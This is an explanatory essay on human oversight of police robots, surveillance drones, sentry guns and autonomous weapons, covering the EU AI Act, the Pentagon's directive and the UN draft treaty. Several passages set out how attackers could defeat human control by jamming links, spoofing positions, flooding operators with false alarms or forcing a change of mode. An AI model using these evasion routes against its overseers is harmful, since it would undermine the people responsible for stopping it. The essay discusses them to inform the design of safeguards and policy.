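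San Francisco tried to decide in advance whether police could use robots to deliver potentially lethal force. On 29 November 2022 its Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 to allow this in extreme circumstances. The San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots 22-172* (2022) says that trained officers would control the robots remotely and that the department had no plans to fit them with guns. A robot could carry an explosive charge to break into a building or incapacitate a violent suspect, and only three senior officers could authorise this.

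The department classed the charge as intermediate force, but moved it to a higher category if it caused serious injury or death. The officer authorising the charge therefore couldn't know beforehand which category would apply.

A week later, after protests, the supervisors unanimously backed a version that banned robots from using lethal force for now and sent the question back to a committee. Fortune's *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots patrol* (2022) reports that the new version still let robots scout dangerous scenes and remove bombs. Police in nearby Oakland had wanted robots armed with shotguns, but settled for pepper spray after the public objected.

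San Francisco's police chief, William Scott, argued that his officers needed the option of using robots for lethal force in case of a mass killing. The ACLU of Northern California's *Lessons from San Francisco's Killer Robot Debate* counters that robots make lethal force more likely because they let officers kill impersonally and at a distance. It adds that the city's police were 9.7 times more likely to kill Black people than white people between 2013 and 2021. That figure suggests who would bear the risk if robots did increase lethal force, but it isn't evidence that they would. Police have killed with robots too rarely for anyone to measure the effect.

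An attacker who jams the control link of a robot carrying a live bomb can stop its operator from driving the bomb away from a hostage. A sensible design would require a fresh command to detonate, so that the bomb stays inert if the link is lost.

### Drones that answer emergency calls

The more autonomous police drones mostly carry cameras. *Autonomous Cybersecurity and AI Risk Management for Uncrewed Systems* (Sheh, Geappen and Harriss) describes "drone as first responder" systems, which keep drones in weatherproof pods on rooftops. When an emergency call comes in, a drone takes off by itself, flies to the scene with little human help, and returns to its pod to charge. Software handles the flight, and people decide how to respond to what the camera shows.

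Police drones often connect to the dispatch system, digital maps, mobile networks and a supplier's cloud service. An attacker may use the drone only as the least protected way into these systems, which he can then hold to ransom. He could also spoof the drone's position so that the system labels its video with the wrong location. Although the drone is unarmed, officers who act on that video may force their way into the wrong house.

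Automation can also leave the operator with a sudden emergency. Sheh and colleagues give the example of a drone that corrects for wind so well that flying it feels the same as in still air. The operator may not notice the wind rising until it is too strong for the software, and then she has much less time to react than if she had been correcting for it herself.

### South Korea's sentry gun

Samsung Techwin's SGR-A1 is a fixed robot gun for the demilitarised zone (DMZ), the strip about 4 km wide between North and South Korea. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) reports that South Korea first tested it there in 2010. It uses cameras and heat and motion detectors to find people up to two miles away by day. It can call out a warning, recognise someone dropping a weapon and raising their hands, and fire a machine gun at up to 800 metres.

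The machine finds and tracks people by itself, but sources disagree about whether a person has to approve each shot. Human Rights Watch (2012) wrote that the gun fires if a human gives the command. Samsung said in 2007 that a person must engage a key before pressing the fire button, and a spokesman said in 2010 that the robots cannot fire automatically. Velez-Green nevertheless considers it reliably reported that the gun has an automatic mode with a human supervisor, citing a study for the US Office of Naval Research, Ronald Arkin and several news organisations.

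One of Velez-Green's arguments is weak. He infers that the robot could make the final decision to shoot because the leader of Samsung's team said in 2007 that a human "should" make it, but an engineer might say the same about a gun with no automatic mode. Many later reports may also rely on the same few early ones. OhmyNews' *DMZ 돌아다니는 '살인병기'... 미 언론 질문에 침묵한 한국*, a commentary from August 2026, also describes manual and automatic modes. It adds that South Korea's defence ministry declined to comment when an American military newspaper asked in 2010. Samsung may have designed an automatic mode but left it out of the guns at the border, or the army may never have switched it on.

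Whether a gun needs human approval to fire matters most when an attacker cuts the link to its supervisor. A gun that needs approval stops firing, which leaves a gap in the defences, while one in automatic mode keeps firing and can no longer be stopped remotely. Velez-Green describes a second switch on the gun itself, but someone would have to approach the gun while it could still fire. He accepts that even a quick stop would probably come too late for the first people it wrongly shot.

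He still supports automatic guns in the DMZ. South Korea has to defend a 250 km line, and waves of attackers could overwhelm operators who must approve every shot. A stronger defence might also deter the North from attacking. He says there are no civilians in the zone, which is why Samsung's engineers programmed the gun to treat any human there as an enemy. He thinks the same gun would do more harm than good on the US–Mexican border, where most people who cross illegally are not a military threat.

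The DMZ is not empty enough for this argument to hold. A South Korean farming village, Daeseong-dong, lies inside it. In July 2025 an unarmed North Korean civilian crossed the line between the two countries, and South Korean soldiers guided him to safety. A robot that recognises surrender would help some defectors, but not one who is carrying a child.

### Fewer guards and more cameras

South Korea's current plans mostly concern surveillance. The defence minister wants to cut troops at frontline guard posts from about 22,000 to 6,000 (Yun, 2026, *South Korea plans major cut to frontline troops*). After critics warned of gaps in surveillance, he said that 6,000 was a target for around 2040 and that the army would review each stage (ABC Color, 2026, *Seúl aclara que la reducción de tropas en frontera intercoreana será "gradual"*). The first specialised border security groups are due in October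 2027, and the army will assess them before it forms larger brigades (Hwang, 2026, *Army plans new GOP security units as border surveillance shifts toward AI*; GOPs are general outposts along the border).

Software will detect movement, classify what it finds, estimate the risk and alert an operator, while people still make the most important decisions. Spider's Web's *Usuwają tysiące żołnierzy z granicy. Ich miejsce zajmą maszyny* (2026) warns that such systems can raise false alarms, mistake animals for people and work less well in rain, fog or interference.

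An opponent could exploit those false alarms. Suppose an operator needs two minutes to check each one. If balloons or animals trigger 500 alarms in an hour, the army would need about 17 operators to keep up (500 × 2 / 60). With only five on duty, most alarms would go unchecked, and a real intruder could be among them. The troops who used to stand guard would by then be at bases farther back.

The army also wants robots to take over dangerous work inside the DMZ, where a North Korean mine injured three soldiers in September 2026. The Korea Times' *Army chief proposes deploying robots in DMZ in talks with Brunson* (2026) reports that the army chief, General Kim Kyu-ha, wants thorough testing first, because a drone or robot could stray over the border and set off an incident. A geofence could help, but an opponent could provoke an incident by spoofing the robot's position and leading it across.

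### Patrol and inspection at critical sites

A patrol robot at a power station can plan its route, avoid obstacles and flag an open gate. An inspection drone can look for cracks in a transmission tower. People decide whether to call the police, send a repair crew or switch off the line. These robots mainly provide information, so an attacker can do a lot of damage by corrupting that information. If an attacker shifts an inspection drone's reported position by one tower, engineers may repair a sound tower and miss the cracked one.

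Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that critical infrastructure needs hybrid governance because neither full automation nor simple human override is sufficient. An AI system trained on past data can cope with normal variation, but a crisis may involve events its makers never imagined. The software may then fail to act, or repeat a response that no longer fits. Such errors do more damage in infrastructure because its parts depend on one another, so a fault in the electricity supply can spread to communications and then to water.

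An override button doesn't solve this, because in a crisis people are stressed and overloaded with information, and their judgement is biased. Some electrical faults also spread faster than anyone can react. But people are better than machines at interpreting unfamiliar situations and weighing competing values. Sharma and Pursiainen therefore propose four modes of oversight. The last column below applies these modes to a lost link, a case Sharma and Pursiainen don't analyse.

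| Mode | The person's role | When to use it | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | None in routine operation, within built-in limits | Routine tasks, and reactions too fast for people, such as balancing a power grid in milliseconds | Carries on within its limits |
| Human on the loop | Watches and can take over | Predictive maintenance and steady operation | Carries on unsupervised unless it has a rule to stop |
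| Human in the loop | Must approve the action first | Restoring or reconfiguring a service, where an error could do major harm | Waits, so the service may stay off |
| Human in command | Sets goals, limits and thresholds for escalation | Unexpected crises, disaster recovery and cyberwarfare | Keeps to the last limits it received |

The choice of mode depends on how complex and risky the task is, how bad an error would be, how quickly someone must act, what the law and ethics require, how much attention the operator can spare, and whether people or software do the task better. One system can use several modes at once. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend human approval by default for hospital robots. For robots that inspect pipes and dams, they recommend supervision, with human approval required for any intervention that affects safety or supply.

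The paper is conceptual and contains no field test, so it can't show that a plant run this way would have fewer or shorter failures. It also doesn't settle how a system should recognise that a crisis has begun and change modes. An attacker might trigger that change, for example by faking a fault that makes the software stop and wait for approval.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classes certain uses of AI as high-risk. These include safety components in electricity, water, gas, heating and road traffic, some police uses, and systems that detect people for border control. Being able to fly itself does not alone make a police drone high-risk.

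Article 14 of the Act requires designers to make high-risk systems that people can effectively oversee, in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that the Act doesn't ban fully automated operation. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must also stay aware of automation bias and be able to disregard or reverse the output and halt the system in a safe state, through a stop button or something similar.

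A radio stop button does not work when its signal is jammed, so a robot at a contested site also needs a rule for stopping by itself.

An EU amending law of July 2026 postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as infrastructure and border control, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, according to The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026).

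The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If police borrow an army's surveillance drone for a high-risk use, the exclusion no longer applies. A government could still try to avoid the rules by calling a border system a matter of national security. South Korea's AI law also exempts defence, according to OhmyNews, which complains that the country has hardly debated its sentry gun.

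### How the case differs from war

The case for hybrid governance is stronger for surveillance, patrol and inspection than for war. A ground robot that loses contact can usually stop where it is and wait for a guard to walk over, so its software can do routine work without having to handle every emergency alone. Stopping is not always possible or safe, because a drone over a crowd needs somewhere to land and a stopped patrol robot leaves a gate unwatched. These robots are also reused, so their owners can collect thousands of hours of evidence about their failures, unlike the owners of single-use attack drones.

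The case for letting a machine continue without contact is much weaker when it is using force. In war, a hybrid drone's main advantage is that it can finish an attack after jamming cuts its link. Police can seldom justify that, because a suspect may drop his gun in the seconds after the operator last saw him, and force would then no longer be necessary. A police robot should therefore hold fire if its link fails. The drawback is that officers may have to go in themselves when a gunman is still shooting, but in most other cases they can keep their distance and try again.

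## What governments require and what they are negotiating

No treaty deals specifically with a drone that loses contact with its operator and keeps attacking. Armed forces follow the general law of war and their own governments' policies, while diplomats have discussed common rules for more than a decade. The American policy is public and unusually detailed, so it is the clearest example of what a government can require.

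### The Pentagon's directive

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Its central rule is that weapons with autonomous functions must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". Tan notes that in 2016 American diplomats called this vagueness deliberate, because the right level depends on the environment in which the weapon operates.

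Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that there is no requirement for a human in the loop, although officials and commentators often cite one. A commander can exercise judgement before launch and then let the software pick the targets.

The main safeguard is review by senior officials. Three must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

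Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review if they have no autonomous mode. Supervised weapons such as the Phalanx gun are also exempt when they defend bases, crewed vehicles or ships against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The 2023 revision added an exemption for supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons that select people, but they always need senior approval because these defensive exemptions cover only weapons that fire at objects.

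The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) also lists what the reviewers must verify. Before development, they check that the design and the plan for using the weapon account for risks to anyone who is not a target. Before fielding, they check that it has been tested under realistic conditions, including enemy action, and that there is a way to detect changes in its surroundings, data or use. Engineers must also have shown that they can reprogram it quickly, which matters if an opponent finds a decoy that reliably fools it.

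A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures change substantially. This makes it harder for a unit to widen a mission envelope quietly. But the rule wouldn't cover the clearest case of widening so far, in which the range of Ukrainian terminal guidance grew from 400 to 2,000 metres. An American drone with the same feature would count as semi-autonomous at either distance, so the review would not apply to it.

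If there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The 2012 directive excluded the legal review from any waiver. The waiver clause in the 2023 version omits that exclusion, but another paragraph still requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews.

### The missing sentence on lost links

The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive had an explicit rule for jamming. If an uncrewed platform carried a semi-autonomous weapon and its communications degraded or failed, the weapon could engage only targets that an authorised person had already selected. The department left that rule out in 2023.

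The change is smaller than it looks. The old sentence was a condition for ordinary approval, so the makers of a drone that searched for new targets under jamming could still have asked for senior approval. The 2023 directive has nearly the same effect through its definitions. A drone designed to start searching when its link fails has an autonomous mode, so it does not qualify for the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons.

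The 2023 revision is less clear about what a drone must not do when jammed. Engineers could read this in one sentence of the 2012 text, but now have to work it out from a definition and a list of exemptions. The revision did tighten the rule about stopping or asking the operator, which now covers the intended area as well as the intended time.

That rule applies only once the weapon has reached its time or area limit, so a jammed drone that is still within both limits may continue.

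### Doctrine, a deadline and a new command

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, the manual for how American forces decide what to attack. The Pentagon did not publish the revision, but Bloomberg reviewed a copy, and NDTV ran Bloomberg's report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a person starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

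The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but provides none. The chapter is a forecast and authorises no new weapons. Asked about it, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official was describing current practice, which the department could change without breaking its own policy, as Horowitz's point about the directive implies.

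Human monitoring of the kind the doctrine envisions would also stop whenever an opponent jammed the link.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, to update the directive within 90 days. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires the new version to respect the chain of command and to fit a policy of faster AI adoption. The paragraph on the directive does not mention human judgement over the use of force, but the memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. On a literal reading, a drone that has lost its link is not controllable until contact returns.

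A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid revision. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce them if it fielded weapons faster, shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes how the order made a relatively obscure policy document the focus of an argument in Washington. The update was due on 3 September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it.

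Hegseth also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, which could affect who checks the weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it should reach initial capability by October 2027 and that Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities". Under the 2023 directive, the armed services mostly design and test weapons and train operators, while combatant commanders use the weapons within the approved limits. Special Operations Command already does both. If the new command does too, the organisation under most pressure to put drones into action would also run many of their tests. The senior review and the Pentagon's test director would still be outside it.

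The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teach the principles had filled three of its ten posts.

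Ten projects are too few to give a reliable rate. Even if the GAO had picked them at random, the share of all such projects with unaligned requirements could be anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent. Some of the ten were at an early stage, and the group included surveillance and planning tools as well as weapons. The answers on monitoring are still worrying, because a drone's error rate can change as soon as the enemy adapts.

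### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic supplied AI models for the Pentagon's classified networks, and its contract became a test of whether a supplier can set limits on autonomy. In a public statement in February 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, supported partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine and said fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. But he said current frontier models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability. The company also refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans.

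The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement. It wanted permission to use the model for all lawful purposes, and argued that a company should not dictate how the armed forces make operational decisions.

The two sides therefore agreed more about the weapons than about who should have final authority over them. The Pentagon's directive is a policy that the department can revise or waive. "All lawful purposes" would cover any weapon that a later version of the directive allowed, but a contractual limit would stay in force until Anthropic agreed to change it.

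When Anthropic refused, Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk, a label that restricts the use of its products in defence work. The company sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures against it. In April a federal appeals court in Washington, hearing a separate challenge, refused to suspend a designation while the case continued. The judges gave more weight to the government's control over military technology during a war than to the financial harm to one company. They did not decide whether the designation was lawful or whether AI is ready to choose targets.

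The June memorandum supports the Pentagon's position. According to the White House, it requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, subject to temporary waivers.

Dependability is a good reason for the first rule, because a weapon isn't fully available if its supplier can switch it off during a battle. The rule is weaker as an answer to Amodei's objection. A supplier who won't sell a model for a task because it thinks the model does that task badly is giving the buyer information about reliability, which the buyer still has to check.

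### What other governments say

Britain's 2022 policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", but it does not require a person to choose each target. In 2023 a House of Lords committee asked the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, and the government declined. Supporters of letting software choose targets can argue that the policy already permits this in simple surroundings, such as open sea, while opponents can reply that human involvement means little if nobody knows what the weapon will hit.

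Ukraine's defence ministry says that a person decides on each strike, although its former minister disclosed the use in Crimea of a drone that chose its own targets. Ukraine has an unusually strong reason not to rule out such drones, because it is under attack from an enemy that is testing them.

Russia argues that existing humanitarian law makes new binding rules unnecessary. It voted against UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024. Its officials describe human control broadly enough to include limits set before launch, so a drone like the V2U would count as under human control.

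China has supported a ban, but only on a very narrow class of weapon. In a 2022 working paper, it listed five features of unacceptable autonomous weapons: lethality, no human intervention during the whole task, no way to terminate the weapon once it starts, indiscriminate killing, and learning that takes it beyond human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to be banned, the ban would not cover a drone that hunts people for an hour and then switches itself off.

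Israel also regards existing law as sufficient and has opposed a new treaty. It argues that autonomy may sometimes make attacks more precise and reduce harm to civilians. It says its officers approve each target, but it describes this as its own practice rather than a rule it wants other countries to accept.

Since 2014, governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiaries and blinding lasers. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so any one government can block an agreement.

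### The UN text

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) is the draft that the CCW's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems was negotiating as of 18 December 2025. It characterises such a system as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person has set the parameters of its targets or uses it only to damage objects.

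Three of the draft's four main prohibitions mostly apply existing law to a new kind of weapon. States may not use these weapons if they are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with humanitarian law. States may not use any of them to attack civilians. They also should not make, acquire or transfer weapons that can't be used lawfully, apart from the minimum needed for training and countermeasures.

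The other prohibition, which matters more in a contested environment, forbids using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack cannot be "anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. A drone that is lawful to use over open sea could therefore be unlawful to use over a market. A commander who knows that an opponent is spoofing navigation signals would have to consider whether she can still anticipate where the drone will go.

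The draft then calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures that states should take:

- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations;
- limit the types of target, duration, area and number of attacks;
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention;
- make sure people can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself;
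- confine it to a defined perimeter and to "military objects".

The second measure is almost exactly a mission envelope. But the draft sets no numbers for duration or area, so one army could satisfy the measure with a limit of five minutes over an airfield and another with a limit of five hours over a province.

The experts rearranged and changed the draft before their September 2026 session. The ICRC described a July version in a working paper, which makes it possible to compare the two on several points:

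| Subject | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Effects that nobody can anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | Use prohibited, in paragraph 32 |
| Human judgement and control | General requirement with five measures | Requirement in paragraph 36, with measures (a) to (d) |
| Permitted targets | "Military objects" | No restriction to military objectives by nature |
| Predictability | States should make sure that people understand the weapon's capabilities and limits | Adds requirements for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability |
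| Testing | Includes realistic simulations of operational use | Includes realistic and variable operational environments |
| Attacks on people | No specific ban | No specific ban |

The July draft is stronger on engineering. Knowing that a detector often fails in snow is useful, but a requirement for adequate predictability could keep that detector out of a winter war. Testing in variable environments is also closer to the conditions an opponent will impose. Neither version gives a threshold for "adequately" predictable, so an army would still decide for itself how many wrong strikes to accept.

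In September, 128 countries agreed on a characterisation of autonomous weapons that, as InfoCom reports it, closely matches the December wording. The agreement itself was progress after years of dispute over definitions, because the description is based on what a weapon can do and doesn't require it to learn or to be impossible to stop.

### What the ICRC wants added

The ICRC considered the July draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, but it named two serious omissions. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Its wording covers any weapon with a target profile that represents people and any weapon triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact", a phrase also used in the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

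The ICRC warns that these weapons endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers, and that armed groups and criminals may acquire them. The ban would still allow a drone to attack a tank with a crew inside, because the target profile describes the tank.

The second proposal would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Other objects become military objectives only through their use, purpose or location. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while but returns to ordinary service before the strike; the bus would look the same on camera in both roles.

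The ICRC says earlier drafts contained this restriction and cites the December text, but that text has the looser phrase "military objects", which could include a bus while it carries troops. The ICRC's proposal would therefore restore a limit that the July draft had dropped and make it stricter than it was in December.

The ICRC's rule would also have made a difference at Zaporizhzhia. A propane tank at a petrol station is not military by nature, so the rule would have barred any army from programming a drone to search for one on its own. The rule would hamper forces whose enemies travel in ordinary vans, as both armies in Ukraine do, because a person would have to select each van. Terminal guidance could still complete the attack.

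### The jammed drone under both sets of rules

The table shows what each of the two texts allows the drone heading for the radar vehicle to do after the link fails, assuming that the attack otherwise complies with the law of war.

| What the drone does | US directive, 2023 | UN draft, December 2025 | With the ICRC's two additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aborts | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Continues to the vehicle the operator marked | Allowed without senior review, within the intended time and area | Allowed; probably not an autonomous weapon, since a person selected the target | Allowed |
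| Searches a fenced airfield for another radar vehicle for five minutes | Allowed after senior approval | Allowed if commanders can anticipate and limit its effects | Allowed |
| Searches a busy town for radar vehicles for an hour | Needs senior approval, which it should struggle to get | Probably prohibited, because its effects are so hard to limit | Probably prohibited |
| Searches for armed men | Needs senior approval | No specific ban | Prohibited |

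Both texts allow the drone to finish an attack on the chosen vehicle, and neither specifically requires it to detect a bus that has pulled up alongside. The American review checks risks to non-targets, but semi-autonomous drones do not go through it. They still need testing and a legal review, and someone would have to ask at those stages how the drone responds to the bus.

Neither text requires that a person be able to recall the drone during every attack. The American rule on time and area lets a jammed drone continue within those limits. The UN draft calls for timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism for the weapon to destroy or disable itself, so a timer would be enough, even though a timer can't respond to the bus.

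The classification in the second row is less certain if the drone's software can also search for targets. The UN characterisation depends on what the weapon can do, and an operator who marks targets now may later leave the choice to the software. The American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on how the military intends the weapon to operate. Tan cites Anduril's Altius drones, which may be able to complete a mission alone but reportedly need an operator's consent to attack. A rule hidden in the mission settings for what such a drone does when it loses contact with its operator could determine whether it counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous.

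In a harder case that Tan also describes, a brigade sends a swarm to attack a tank formation that a reconnaissance drone saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. The American directive lets an operator select a formation as a group, but it doesn't settle whether the swarm may hunt for the individual tanks. If it may, the operator's selection has turned into a search of an area that could also contain tanks from another unit. The safer reading is that the selection lapses when the group breaks up, in which case a jammed swarm would have to abort.

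Neither text contains the strict version of hybrid governance, in which losing its link never gives a drone permission to attack. The 2012 directive came close for semi-autonomous weapons. The UN draft forbids significant changes to mission parameters without human intervention. An army could argue that people intervened when they programmed the drone to start searching if jammed, though one more sentence in the draft could rule out that argument.

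### Two more years of talks

The UN Secretary-General had wanted states to finish a binding treaty by the end of 2026. At the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva that November, members instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument remained possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states in a General Assembly committee had supported negotiations. Both descriptions are accurate. The experts' mandate has expanded from working on elements of an instrument to developing the instrument itself, but governments that oppose a treaty have not yet conceded anything.

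Supporters could also leave the CCW. After its members failed to agree on a ban on anti-personnel mines in 1996, a group of states negotiated one elsewhere within about a year. That route removes the veto but leaves out some of the armies that matter most. Russia, China and the United States never joined the mine treaty.

### For and against binding rules

The first argument for a treaty is that national policy changes easily. The American rule on lost links lasted from 2012 to 2023, and a president then ordered another revision within 90 days. A treaty would bind later governments until they withdrew. It could also settle questions that humanitarian law leaves open, such as how long one attack may last or whether a machine may select people as targets. CCW members did something similar in 1995, when they banned blinding laser weapons before armies had deployed them widely.

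Opponents of a new treaty point out that the law already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. But that law helps most after an attack, when a court has to determine what a commander knew. Engineers can build a limit on targets or duration into a weapon, and commanders can check it before launch.

A more serious objection is that compliance is hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but whether a drone searches for targets depends on software that an army can change in minutes. A government might therefore honour the treaty while its enemy cheats. Investigators can sometimes work out afterwards what a drone was programmed to do, as at Zaporizhzhia, but armies that expect this will encrypt their software.

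Countries under threat may also abandon their commitments. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave the mine treaty because of the danger from Russia. They might reject a ban on drones that keep working under jamming for the same reason. But the December draft is much less restrictive than the mine treaty. It allows terminal guidance and even area searches within limits, so a state could accept it and keep most of the military benefit of autonomy.

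That flexibility also reduces what a treaty would achieve. A country that already tests and reviews its weapons as the American directive requires might have to change little, unless the negotiators adopt the ICRC's ban on targeting people. The prohibitions in the December draft are firm, but the measures on human control are also only things that states "should" do. If a binding protocol kept that wording, a government that ignored the limits on time and area could easily deny that it had broken the treaty.
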